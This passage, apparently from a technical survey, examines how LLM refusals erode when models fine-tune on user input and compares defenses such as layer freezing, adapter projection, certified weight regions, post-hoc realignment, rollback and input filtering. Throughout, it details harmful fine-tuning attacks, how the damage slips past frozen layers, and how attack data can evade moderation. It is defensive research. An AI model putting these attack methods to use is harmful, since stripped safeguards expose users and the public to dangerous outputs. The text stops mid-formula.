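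Wei and colleagues' test used only harmless examples, so harmful data can't explain why their freeze failed. The kind of freeze may better explain the disagreement. They froze scattered weights, so every layer could still change what it computed. SPPFT freezes whole layers, which fixes what those layers compute, although the layers below them can still alter their input.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested layer freezing against an attacker who trains the rest of the model. They fine-tuned six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful question-answer pairs until the models stopped refusing. They then ran each damaged model alongside the original and replaced the damaged model's internal state at one layer with the original's. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this restored most refusals at layer 15 but almost none a few layers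 lower. This result suggested freezing every layer up to about that depth, so they repeated the attack with layers 0 to 17 frozen.

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful requests afterwards, as a range over three training runs. The original model refused 92–96%. The last column is a control with the same number of layers frozen at the top of the model.

| Training data | Nothing frozen (%) | Layers 0–17 frozen (%) | Top 18 layers frozen (%) |
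|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful examples | 0–5 | 91–96 | 16–24 |
| 100 harmful examples | 0 | 0–1 | 0 |
| 5 harmful, 95 ordinary | 0–10 | 74–92 | 2–6 |
| 15 harmful, 85 ordinary | 0–2 | 8–14 | 0–2 |

The same freeze defends very well against five harmful examples and still holds at ten, but it fails by 25 and is useless at 100. Two studies of layer freezing could therefore reach opposite conclusions just by using different amounts of harmful data. Lee and colleagues also froze the exact layers published for SPPFT on four models and trained all the other layers on 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates fell to between 0% and 19%, similar to the rates when they froze the same number of layers elsewhere.

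The choice of measure could explain more of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a standard refusal phrase. A separate safety classifier rated all six models' answers as less harmful with the freeze than without it. For OLMo-2-13B, the harmful share dropped from about 90% to between 23% and 63%. Some of the frozen models' answers repeated the request and remarked that it was illegal. The freeze would look more effective in an evaluation that counts harmful answers than in one that counts refusals.

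Lee and colleagues also found direct evidence for alternative pathways. In the ordinary attack on Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the original state at layer 15 was enough to bring refusals back, even though the attack had also changed the layers above. After the attack with layers 0 to 17 frozen, refusals came back only when the researchers restored the state at layer 27 or 28, so the damage had moved to later layers. As they froze more layers, the total change to the weights shrank to 55% of the unrestricted attack's, but the average change to each trainable matrix grew to 157%.

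Training only the last layer on 100 harmful examples cut refusals to 13% or less on four of the six models. The two OLMo models were more resistant, and the larger one still refused at least 90% of requests. With the first three quarters of Llama-3.1-8B frozen, the same attack reduced refusals to 1% or less. Tandon and colleagues' long-context system trains only some layers in the last quarter of the network, but freezing the rest does not by itself make it safe.

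Freezing the lower layers may still suit updates that last only a few steps. Lee and colleagues trained for three epochs in batches of four, and the freeze worked with ten examples (about nine steps) but failed with 25 (about 21 steps). Feng and colleagues' sessions last eleven steps, which falls between the two. Those sessions contain questions without harmful answers, which ought to be easier to withstand, but the learning rates and optimizers also differ between the two studies. The freeze is also worth testing against the attack on per-request updates, because that attack uses only five examples and the freeze would add no delay.

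A provider would first have to decide what to freeze. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran four methods of locating safety-critical parameters on ten sets of harmful prompts. They could not reproduce the SPPFT layers at all. With the scoring method above, only 28% to 46% of the weights found in at least one search were found in all ten. After they removed the weights that also matter for ordinary instructions, the overlap was 15% to 26%.

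This measure can be low even when the searches share most of their weights. If each search found 1,000 weights, 900 common to all ten and 100 unique to that search, the overlap would be $900/(900 + 10 \times 100)$, or 47%. The searches may therefore agree on a sizeable core. But a provider that relied on one set of prompts would leave some relevant weights unprotected, and because some safety weights also support general abilities, freezing more of them further restricts what the model can learn. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, try to reduce this sharing before fine-tuning by separating the neurons used for safety from those the model uses for everything. They report that this preserves safety during later training, though a cleaner separation would not by itself prevent training from weakening safety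 in another way.

### Why an adapter gets past frozen weights

Test-time training with LoRA already freezes every original weight, and refusals still weaken, as Antonelli and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both found. The reason is that the adapter adds its own output to that of the layer:

$$(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx.$$

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose that the first output is a refusal signal. The model refuses when this signal is above 1. For a harmful request with $x = (1, 1)$, the original layer gives

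$$Wx = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the model refuses. Now let training on user input produce the adapter

$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.75 & -0.75 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad BAx = \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

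The layer's output becomes $(0.5, 2)$. The refusal signal has dropped below 1 and the model complies, although $W$ is exactly as it was.

LoRA freezes only the stored weights $W$. The layer behaves as if its matrix were $W + BA$, and every entry of that matrix can differ from the original. Lee and colleagues' freeze is stricter because they added no adapter to the frozen layers.

The provider can let the adapter train but stop it from changing the refusal signal. If $u$ is a unit vector along the safety direction, here $(1, 0)$, the matrix $P = I - uu^\top$ removes anything that points along $u$. Applied to the adapter, it gives

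$$PBA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -0.75 & -0.75 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The output is now $(2, 2)$. The refusal signal is back at 2, and the second output keeps what the adapter learned. The refusal signal stays unchanged for any adapter and any input, because $u^\top P = 0$ and therefore $u^\top (W + PBA)x = u^\top W x$. SaLoRA, a 2025 method, applies this idea by making the adapter orthogonal to features the model uses for safety.

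This protects only one layer's output for a given input, so the model can still fail to refuse. Suppose an adapter in an earlier layer changes the input from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.2, 1)$. The refusal signal is then 0.4, even with the projection in place. The next layer could also use both outputs and refuse only when the first exceeds the second. It would then refuse on the original output $(2, 1)$ but not on the projected output $(2, 2)$. Applying the projection in every layer limits these failures, but it prevents them completely only if the provider has found every direction that matters. That seems unlikely when searches with different prompts give different results.

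### SafeAnchor: protecting safety directions over several domains

*SafeAnchor* applies a projection of this kind through a series of fine-tunings, which makes it the closest test so far to a model that keeps learning. It works on the adapter's weights instead of the layer's output. Using 500 examples, which include refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, it computes for each layer

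$$F = \frac{1}{500} \sum_{(x, y)} \nabla \log p(y \mid x)\; \nabla \log p(y \mid x)^\top,$$

where the gradients are with respect to the adapter's weights. The eigenvectors of $F$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small change to the adapter has the most effect on these safe answers. About eight per layer account for 90% of the total. If the columns of $V$ are those directions, each training step on user data replaces the gradient $g$ with

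$$g - (1 - \alpha)\, V V^\top g.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes everything in the protected directions. The method sets $\alpha$ higher in layers that matter less for safety, so the model can learn more there. A separate penalty discourages changes in the model's output on the safety examples. After each domain, the system finds the safety directions of the updated model and merges them with the old ones. It also tests the model on 200 harmful prompts and runs 200 steps of replay if refusals have fallen by more than 5%.

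In the main test, Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 5,000 examples each from medicine, law and code, in that order. An extension added finance and science. All the data were harmless. The safety score averages a refusal rate, a truthfulness score and a bias score.

| After training on | Ordinary LoRA | 10% safety data mixed in | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
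| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

After the third domain, Vaccine scored 58.9. Safe LoRA, which projects the adapter after training instead of during it, scored 61.3. Lisa was not among the baselines. The baseline most similar to Lisa was plain mixing, which used safety examples from BeaverTails. *DataRx* found that this collection could make models less safe, so better safety data might narrow the gap.

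Strict projection produced most of the improvement, raising the safety score after three domains from 43.6 to 79.6 by itself. It lowered performance on the new tasks by 4.4 points, and the adaptive version recovered more than half of that. The safety score combines three measures, so it doesn't show how much refusals alone changed. One test measured only refusals, using harmful requests with suffixes optimized to defeat them. The SafeAnchor model refused 78.4% of these requests, compared with 31.2% for ordinary LoRA.

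Even if refusals were perfectly protected, harmful answers could still become more likely. In the two-weight example from the section on user updates, the movement is $(0.6, 0.3)$, and the gradients are $(2, 1)$ for the harmful answer and $(-1, 0.5)$ for the refusal. Projecting the movement away from the refusal's gradient leaves $(0.24, 0.48)$. To first order, the refusal's probability no longer changes, since $-0.24 + 0.24 = 0$. But the harmful answer's log-probability still rises by $0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96$, which raises its probability from 1% to about 2.6%, compared with 4.5% without the projection. Booster targets the harmful answer's gradient, so it might complement the projection, but nobody seems to have combined them.

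For a per-request update, the provider could find the safety directions once, in advance, and reuse them for every request. The constrained training made each step about 18% slower. The search for directions took about 12 minutes per domain, which is too slow to repeat after each message in a session. Without repeated searches, SafeAnchor scored 5.1 points lower over three domains of roughly 940 training steps each. A session is far shorter, so the original directions would probably stay accurate enough. As with replay, though, these directions may not cover the request that an attacker is working towards.

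Shared updates allow time for the search, but with SafeAnchor the safety score still fell by about 2 points per domain, at a nearly steady rate. If each release of a shared model lowered the score as much, a provider releasing every five hours would see it fall to half its original value in about five days. Real releases could lower it by more or less than these domains did, but any steady loss eventually becomes large, so the provider would need to restore safety periodically as well as slow its decline. The researchers also warn that a long enough series could use up the directions left for learning, although they saw no sign of this after five domains.

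### Certified regions of weights

The methods described so far may slow the loss of refusals, but none gives a guarantee. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, take a different approach. They compute a region $T$ around the current weights in which every possible model meets a chosen standard, and then keep all updates inside it. If $\phi$ measures failure, the region must satisfy

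$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\theta', x, y)\right] \le \delta \qquad \text{for every } \theta' \in T,$$

where the average is over the inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$ that the provider cares about. After any training step, the system moves the new weights to the nearest point in $T$. The guarantee then holds whatever data caused the change and whatever algorithm made it.

Finding the largest such region exactly is intractable, so the method uses only simple shapes, such as a box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. The algorithm calculates an upper bound on failure that holds for every model in the box, and enlarges the box as far as it can while keeping that bound below $\delta$. Moving an update back into the box is trivial. If a weight's limits are 0.8 and 1.1 and training pushes it to 1.4, the system sets it to 1.1.

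This suits user-driven updates unusually well. The provider does the heavy computation in advance, without needing any information about the user's message or how long training will last, because the weights stay inside the certified region after any number of steps. In the one-weight example used to explain Lisa, where the user's data pulled the weight towards 1, a certified region from $-0.4$ to $0.4$ would stop it at 0.4 however many messages the user sent.

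The model would also stop learning at 0.4. The guarantee doesn't cover performance on the new task, so even a region that contains only the original weights is valid. How much a model can learn depends on the region's size and on whether it extends in useful directions. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore let the provider hold the most important weights fixed, to leave more room for the rest, or use a little data from the expected task to shape the region. For a shared model, the provider could also compute a new region around the updated weights, which still meet the standard. The model could then keep changing without losing the guarantee, as long as each new region left it some room.

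Their experiments covered handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), hate-speech classification and adaptation to several languages. They defined failure as one minus task accuracy, and report that the method matched or beat uncertified ways of preventing forgetting. Certifying that a large chatbot refuses harmful requests would be much harder, partly because small changes can compound from layer to layer. For example, if a network has 32 layers that each multiply their input by a single weight of 1, and every weight can move by 10%, an input of 1 can come out as anything from 0.03 to 21. To keep the output from rising by more than 10%, the provider would have to limit each weight's increase to about 0.3%. Real models have connections that carry information past each layer, which should soften this effect, but the calculated bounds tend to be wider than the true range.

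The guarantee also covers an average, which the provider has to estimate from a limited sample, so it holds only with high probability. An attacker may need an answer to just one request. When Feng and colleagues tested adapters without the conversation history, the success rates were 8% on the targeted request and 2.1% on the other 99. These average about 2.2%, so the adapters would pass a certificate that allowed up to 3%. The provider would have to certify narrower groups of requests separately, and each extra condition can only shrink the region.

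Freezing most of the model could make certification more practical. In the 32-layer example, if only the last weight can change, it can move by the full 10%. The OLMo models would be sensible ones to start with because they kept many of their refusals when only the last layer could train. However, training a single layer may not let the model learn much from its users.

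## Realigning the model after it has been updated

A provider can let an update run and repair the model's refusals afterwards, rather than freezing weights to limit what the update can change. This doesn't require the provider to predict the attack. *Antidote* (2024), which proposes one such repair, reports that defenses applied before or during fine-tuning can fail when the learning rate is high or training lasts many epochs. A repair applied to the finished weights should depend less on how the damage happened, which would suit a system whose users influence how long it trains.

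However, a model that keeps learning has no obvious point at which training ends and repairs can be made. Researchers have mostly tested them once, after a single fine-tuning run, and there appears to be no published test of repairs on a model that trains on each message.

### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, treat safety as a direction in the space of weights. Their method, RESTA, starts from an aligned model with weights $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ and trains a copy on about 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. If the copy ends with weights $\theta_{\text{unsafe}}$, the safety vector and the repair are

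$$\delta = \theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\,\delta.$$

They did not subtract the pre-trained model from the aligned one, because alignment also teaches helpfulness and the difference would contain both.

Suppose fine-tuning adds a useful part $u$ and a harmful part $-\lambda\delta$ to the original weights $\theta_{\text{safe}}$. The repair adds $\gamma\delta$, which gives $\theta_{\text{safe}} + u - (\lambda - \gamma)\delta$, so the harmful part disappears when $\gamma = \lambda$. The provider doesn't know $\lambda$, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.5$ for every task.

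RESTA was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on five harmless datasets: everyday instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, plus programming and mathematics. LoRA fine-tuning raised the average share of unsafe answers from 2.2% to 33.6%, and RESTA lowered it to 13.2%. With full fine-tuning, RESTA lowered it from 22.2% to 4.7%. Task performance fell by about 2.4% with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning.

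The questions used to build the vector came from the same set as the test questions, so these results may be too favorable. On a separate set, RESTA still reduced the share of unsafe responses from 18.2% to 5.9% with LoRA. The training data contained no deliberate attack, so the tests provide little evidence about recovery from one.

The same vector worked for all five tasks, so a provider could compute it in advance. But adding it repeatedly with a fixed $\gamma$ would be risky. If each release of a shared model lost $0.1\delta$ and the provider added $0.5\delta$ every time, the model would be $1.2\delta$ beyond its starting point after three releases. In the one case where Bhardwaj and colleagues plotted the effect of $\gamma$, performance stayed close to normal only up to about $\gamma = 1$. If each release lost $0.6\delta$ instead, the model would fall another $0.1\delta$ short of its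 starting point every time. The provider would therefore have to measure the damage and adjust $\gamma$ to match.

### Projecting the update

Safe LoRA, one of the baselines in the *SafeAnchor* tests, changes the update itself. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, compute an alignment matrix for each layer,

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}},$$

usually from the public chat and base versions of the same model. They assume that alignment moved the weights in safe directions, so an update restricted to those directions should do little harm. They give an exact projection and a faster approximation:

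$$\hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F},$$

where $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. The method compares each layer's update $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$ and makes the replacement only if their cosine similarity is below a threshold $\tau$. This leaves most layers' updates intact when the threshold is low.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which answered 3.0% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. A response counted as a successful attack if it contained no standard refusal phrase.

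| Training data | Ordinary LoRA (%) | Safe LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5 | 8.8 |
| Dialogue summaries only | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Alpaca | 86.7 | 6.7 |

The fast formula also shrinks the update, which makes the result in the first row less impressive than it looks. If $V$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.2 and 0.1, then $C$ has entries of about 0.18 and 0.04, so it removes 82% of the update in one direction and 96% in the other. Aligned and base weights often differ only slightly, so the shrinkage in a real layer could be severe. For the harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues projected every layer, and the model's scores for safety and general ability returned almost exactly to their original values, which deleting the adapter would also have achieved.

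The exact formula has a different problem when $V$ is square. If $V$ has an inverse, $\hat{C}$ simplifies to the identity matrix and leaves the update unchanged. If $V$ has no inverse, the formula is undefined. The good results reported for this version presumably depend on how the code handles the calculation.

The second row is better evidence for the method. Projecting only 11% of the layers removed most of the harm and lowered the summary score only from 50.7% to 49.8%, still well above the 34% scored before training. Llama-3-8B needed projection in about 35% of its layers, and its attack success rate fell only from 20.6% to 10.3%.

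Safe LoRA did less well in a later test. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca with up to 20% harmful data. Safe LoRA lowered the average harmful score only from 37.3% to 30.5%, while Lisa lowered it to 14.6%. The threshold $\tau$ may explain some of the disagreement between tests. *SafeMERGE* (2025) tested Safe LoRA on four models and tuned $\tau$ between 0.1 and 1.0. A service that updates on user input would have to choose $\tau$ before seeing the update.

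### Pruning weights or training on one refusal

*Antidote* removes the weights that appear responsible for harmful answers. If $S_{ij}$ measures how strongly weight $W_{ij}$ contributes when the model processes harmful examples, pruning the highest-scoring share $\alpha$ gives

$$W'_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S_{ij} \text{ is in the top share } \alpha, \\ W_{ij} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

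A common pruning score is $S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|x_j\|$, the size of the weight multiplied by the size of its input across the examples. A weight of 0.5 whose input has size 4 scores 2, so it would be removed before a weight of 1 whose input has size 1, which scores 1. Pruning is difficult because weights used for harmful answers may also be used for ordinary ones. Wei and colleagues similarly found that refusing and understanding share weights.

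In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found that a much simpler repair worked better. They trained the damaged model for ten epochs on one example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a short refusal. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of database queries.

| Defense | Attack success (%) | Database task score | Extra GPU-hours |
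|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 99.4 | – |
| Vaccine | 14.6 | 99.4 | 1.09 |
| Lisa | 12.0 | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| Antidote | 10.8 | 92.5 | 0.04 |
| One refusal | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.02 |

The repair also worked on models trained on 100 harmful examples. It reduced the attack success rate from 95.5% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 98.5% to 16.4% for Mistral-7B and from 98.8% to 10.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, leaving each slightly below its original rate. It still worked on Llama-3.1-8B when the attacker had included the same security question with a harmful answer. GPT-4.1 also returned to 0%, although OpenAI's fine-tuning service required ten repair examples instead of one.

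The researchers explain this by breaking the gradient for a refusal into separate directions, each with a strength $\sigma_i$. The share of the gradient's squared size in the strongest $k$ directions is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

With $k = 20$, this was 86% to 95% across four models. Some concentration is automatic, because a text of $n$ tokens can produce at most $n$ such directions in a layer. The directions from one general refusal also overlapped strongly with those from a whole batch, which is a more useful finding. It suggests that different refusals change the model in similar ways, so one may be enough.

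The choice of example still matters. In a test on Llama-2-7B-Chat, three general refusals left attack success at 0.3% or less, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. Adding more examples improved safety little and reduced task performance. Usefulness was measured on database queries, mathematics, summaries and general ability, and these scores would barely change if the model started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

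Training on a refusal has an advantage over adding a fixed vector because the repair partly adjusts to the damage. As in the earlier model of safety steps, the training signal shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely. But this training shares replay's weakness against Feng and colleagues' narrowly targeted attack, because it would barely change a model that still refused the security question. RESTA would change the weights regardless, though perhaps not enough to protect the target request.

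### Finding time for a repair

Realignment has to finish in the time available after each kind of update, which may be the moment before an answer, the gap between two turns of a session, or the hours before a shared model is released.

Tan and colleagues propose Q-realign, a repair suited to the hours before a release. It runs while the provider quantizes the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to serve. For each layer, the method learns a boundary between the aligned model's internal states for harmful and harmless prompts. It then chooses quantization settings that keep harmless states close to their current values and push harmful ones back to their own side of the boundary. In the Alpaca tests with up to 20% harmful data, Q-realign lowered the average harmful score from 37.3% to 7.6%.

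The following table places the five repairs by cost. The last column is an estimate, since the published tests used ordinary fine-tuning.

| Repair | What it needs | Reported time for a 7B model | Where it could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | About 100 harmful question-answer pairs, used in advance | Not given, but the repair is one addition | Before an answer |
| Safe LoRA | Aligned and unaligned weights, no data | 8.6 milliseconds to build the fast matrix | Before an answer |
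| One refusal | One request with a refusal | About 1.2 GPU-minutes | Between turns |
| Antidote | Harmful examples to score the weights | About 2.4 GPU-minutes | Between slow turns or before a release |
| Q-realign | Harmful and harmless prompts | About 40 minutes on one RTX 4090 graphics card | Before a release |

If the model is updated for each request, a provider could store RESTA's safety vector as a second adapter and run it alongside the user's. The layer's output would be $Wx + BAx + \gamma B_s A_s x$, where $BA$ is the user's adapter and $B_s A_s$ is the stored vector. Training on one refusal might also be fast enough. At the speed of the Lisa tests, ten steps would take a little over a second, so much of the reported minute may be setup that a running service could avoid. With either method, the model answers immediately after the repair, so a failed repair could not be corrected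 before the user gets the answer.

If an attacker sends messages automatically, there is no gap between turns within a session. The service could then either delay its reply or use the last repaired adapter, which would not yet reflect the latest messages.

All five repairs would fit into a shared release cycle as short as Cursor's five hours. A personal assistant could leave even more time for repair. *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He et al., 2026) trains an assistant overnight on the tasks it attempted that day. A second model corrects the failed attempts, and the system replays the corrections to check that they work. The assistant first trains on these demonstrations, then uses reinforcement learning to compare its own attempts with corrected ones.

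On a simulated four-day benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 40.8, compared with 21.8 for the best alternative. Nightly training took 1.5 to 2.6 hours on eight GPUs, depending on the model. If the user is away for eight hours, that leaves at least five for a repair and a safety test. Training on one refusal would add almost nothing to the roughly 12 GPU-hours that the smallest model needed each night.

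This kind of update lasts beyond the session, like a shared update, but serves only one user, like a session update. Liu and colleagues start each night's update from the previous night's final weights, so any loss of refusals would carry over. Their benchmark score combines task completion, efficiency and the user's preferences, none of which would reveal such a loss. A provider that adopted this schedule would need to test refusals separately.

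### Repairing the same model repeatedly

A model that keeps learning may need hundreds of repairs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds of attack and repair on Llama-3.1-8B in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*. Each attack used 390 harmful questions, and each repair used 950 examples from a public safety dataset. The attacks and repairs both used ORPO, which trains a model on preferred answers while lowering the odds of rejected ones.

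The early repairs worked well, but the model was less safe after later ones. The attacks also became less effective, and the model's general ability declined modestly. The model did not return to its original state even when the team repaired it with the attack's own questions and reversed the preferred answers. In their setup, each round merges a new adapter into the weights without removing the previous ones, so effects of earlier rounds can remain.

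A weaker safety dataset reduced the share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63% in the first round. In later rounds the share settled at about 77%, so the model can stabilize while still unsafe. These attacks were much harsher than most user-driven updates, but a shared model could go through far more rounds.

Two simple models show why the long-run pattern matters. Suppose each update adds $d$ points of damage and each repair removes a share $s$ of all the damage present. The damage left after a repair settles at

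$$L = \frac{1-s}{s}\,d.$$

If each update lowers the score by 2 points, about the loss per domain in the SafeAnchor tests, and each repair removes 90% of the accumulated damage, only 0.2 points of damage remain after each repair in the long run. But if each repair leaves 0.2 points that later repairs can't remove, the damage keeps growing. With a release every five hours, it would reach about 29 points after 30 days. Five rounds are too few to tell which scenario is closer to the truth, though *The Art of (Mis)alignment* suggests that the scores may eventually stabilize.

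Repairing the model after every update can also do harm. The original Gemma 2 9B resisted most of the attacks, and some repairs then made it less safe than it would have been without them. Providers therefore need a test for whether a repair is worthwhile.

Other maintenance can undo a repair as well. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, applied pairs of defenses in sequence to six models, with each pair covering two different risks among safety, privacy and fairness. They measured how much of the first defense's benefit the second one reversed:

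$$\text{regression} = \frac{S(M_2) - S(M_1)}{S(M_0) - S(M_1)},$$

where $S$ is the risk the first defense targets, $M_0$ is the original model, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the models after the first and second defenses. A value of 1 means that the second defense reversed the whole benefit.

In 57 of the 144 sequences Meng and colleagues tested, the second defense reduced the risk it targeted but weakened the protection from the first. For example, training Gemma-2-2B to forget private information reversed 70% of the benefit of earlier safety training, though the same sequence made the larger Gemma-7B safer. Each sequence was run only once, so it's unclear how often a particular conflict would recur. The researchers also didn't test repairing refusals repeatedly, because the two defenses always targeted different risks.

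A provider could still face this conflict whenever a user asks it to remove personal data from a shared model. Repairing the model's refusals after the removal would protect them from it, but the repair might damage something else. In all 12 sequences that tested this order, one kind of safety training reversed between 19% and 72% of an earlier fairness improvement.

Meng and colleagues reduced such conflicts by penalizing changes to the model's internal states that opposed those made by the first defense. Across six selected cases, this removed the regression while preserving at least about 97% of the second defense's benefit. The method requires measurements from the model before and after the first defense, so a provider would have to save these measurements at each repair.

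### Going back to saved weights

Discarding an update is simpler than repairing it. If the service keeps the user's adapter separate, deleting it restores the original weights exactly, requires no safety data, and takes negligible time. This guarantee holds even if nobody understood the attack, and none of the repairs described here offers it.

A reset restores the weights but leaves the conversation in place. Replies written by the adapted model can still help the attack, as Feng and colleagues showed in a test on Qwen3-8B. The service may also have stored intermediate results computed with the adapted weights to speed up later replies, and it would have to recompute them. For a clean restart, the service should also discard the conversation, or at least regenerate the model's replies. Even then, the model is only as safe as it was before the update.

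Resetting the model erases everything it learned from the user. If a chatbot had adapted to the notation in a student's course, the student can paste the notation back into the conversation, but the model has to learn it again. Frequent resets give an attacker less time to build up damage, but they also leave less time for useful learning. A service that resets after every message is in effect using per-request updates.

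A reset also can't undo a harmful answer that the user has already received. Antonelli and colleagues reset the weights after every request, but their attacks succeeded because the model gave the harmful answer after the update and before the reset. To prevent such answers, a service has to block or repair the update before answering, or check the answer before showing it.

For a shared model, the provider can roll back to an earlier saved version. This gives the same exact guarantee about the weights, but only if the saved version was safe. If refusals weaken gradually, the last version saved before anyone noticed may already be damaged. Suppose a provider releases a version every five hours and discovers a problem that began three days earlier. It would have to discard about 14 releases, along with everything harmless the model learned over that period. Users would also have received answers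 from the damaged versions during those three days.

After a rollback, the provider could recover some of the lost learning by retraining from the saved version without the suspect data. This works best when the data are fixed examples. With reinforcement learning, the stored reactions are to answers from the discarded versions, so they may be less useful for training the older one. Retraining also requires the provider to identify the harmful data, which a rollback alone does not.

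Between keeping and discarding an update, a provider can keep only part of it:

$$W = W_{\text{saved}} + s\,(W_{\text{updated}} - W_{\text{saved}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

Setting $s = 0$ undoes the update entirely, and $s = 0.5$ halves every weight change, useful or harmful. Scaling the update this way would be a good baseline for any repair, especially Safe LoRA, whose fast formula may shrink updates a great deal. A repair is worth its extra complexity only if it preserves more of what the model learned than scaling does at the same level of safety.

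## Screening inputs and checking each update

A provider that could tell damaging updates from harmless ones could refuse the damaging ones and would have much less to repair. It can check an update by reading the text before the model trains on it, comparing the model just before and just after the update, or testing how the updated model behaves.

The evidence here is more direct than for the other defenses because researchers have tried a text filter and a before-and-after comparison on models that were learning from user input. The two methods produced very different results.

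### Filtering the text

Feng and colleagues ran a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, on each of the first eleven messages of their attack sessions and ended a session at the first message it labelled unsafe. The classifier flagged all 100 sessions before the final harmful request, on average at message 6.56.

In a typical session, the adapter had therefore already trained on five or six messages. That did no harm in the test because the session was over. A more lenient service might skip the training step for a flagged message and continue the conversation. This would probably work less well, since the adapter would keep what it had learned from the earlier messages, and the conversation alone can be enough for the attack to succeed.

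The filter probably worked because the updates reliably helped the attacker only when the model trained on harmful messages about the right subject, and a classifier can recognize such messages. But the team did not write its messages to evade a filter, and Huang and colleagues warn in their survey that attackers can make harmful training data look harmless to a moderation model.

The test also doesn't show how often the classifier would flag harmless conversations. Feng and colleagues built 400 harmless sessions from real chat logs, but they ran only a different detector on them. As with Yu and colleagues' jailbreak detector, false alarms could outnumber correct flags because attacks are rare. Suppose a share $\pi$ of messages is harmful, and the filter misses a share $m$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. The share of flagged messages that really are harmful is then

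$$\frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose 1% of a million messages are harmful, and a filter misses 8% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. It catches 9,200 harmful messages and lets 800 through. It also flags 39,600 harmless messages, so fewer than one in five flagged messages is harmful.

The effect of these false alarms depends on what the service does with a flagged message. If it only leaves the message out of training, the user still gets an answer. The model loses 4% of its harmless training text, and the harmful share of the training text falls from 1% to under 0.1%. If the flag ends the session, as in the test above, a harmless user has to pass eleven checks in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.96^{11}$, or about 36%, which is too high for a chat service. A provider would do better with two thresholds,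 a strict one for deciding what the model learns from and a more lenient one for deciding what it answers.

Real errors won't be independent and will probably cluster on people whose work involves overdoses, malware or abuse. A session model would then adapt less to a nurse than to a novelist, and a shared model would learn less from nurses in general. Evidence cited by Hillel and colleagues indicates that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their proportion. If so, the 800 harmful messages that get through could have a larger effect than their small share suggests.

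For shared updates, the provider can also search the embeddings of a whole batch for outliers, as Huang and colleagues suggest. This works only if harmful examples are a small minority, which is likely in a popular service but not in a session where one attacker writes every message.

A text filter can't help when the text contains nothing harmful. In Khattar and colleagues' experiments, for example, training on everyday instructions weakened refusals. To catch such damage, the provider has to examine the update itself.

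### Comparing the model before and after

Antonelli and colleagues propose a detector that ignores the training data altogether. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions $q_i$, each with a short compliant reply $t_i$. The detector measures the reply's perplexity, which is high when the model finds the text surprising. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, for example, the perplexity would be 20. An update that weakens refusals should make compliant replies less surprising. With $\theta$ for the weights before the update and $\theta'$ for the weights after it, the detector computes

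$$D_i = \text{PPL}_{\theta}(t_i \mid q_i) - \text{PPL}_{\theta'}(t_i \mid q_i), \qquad d = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D},$$

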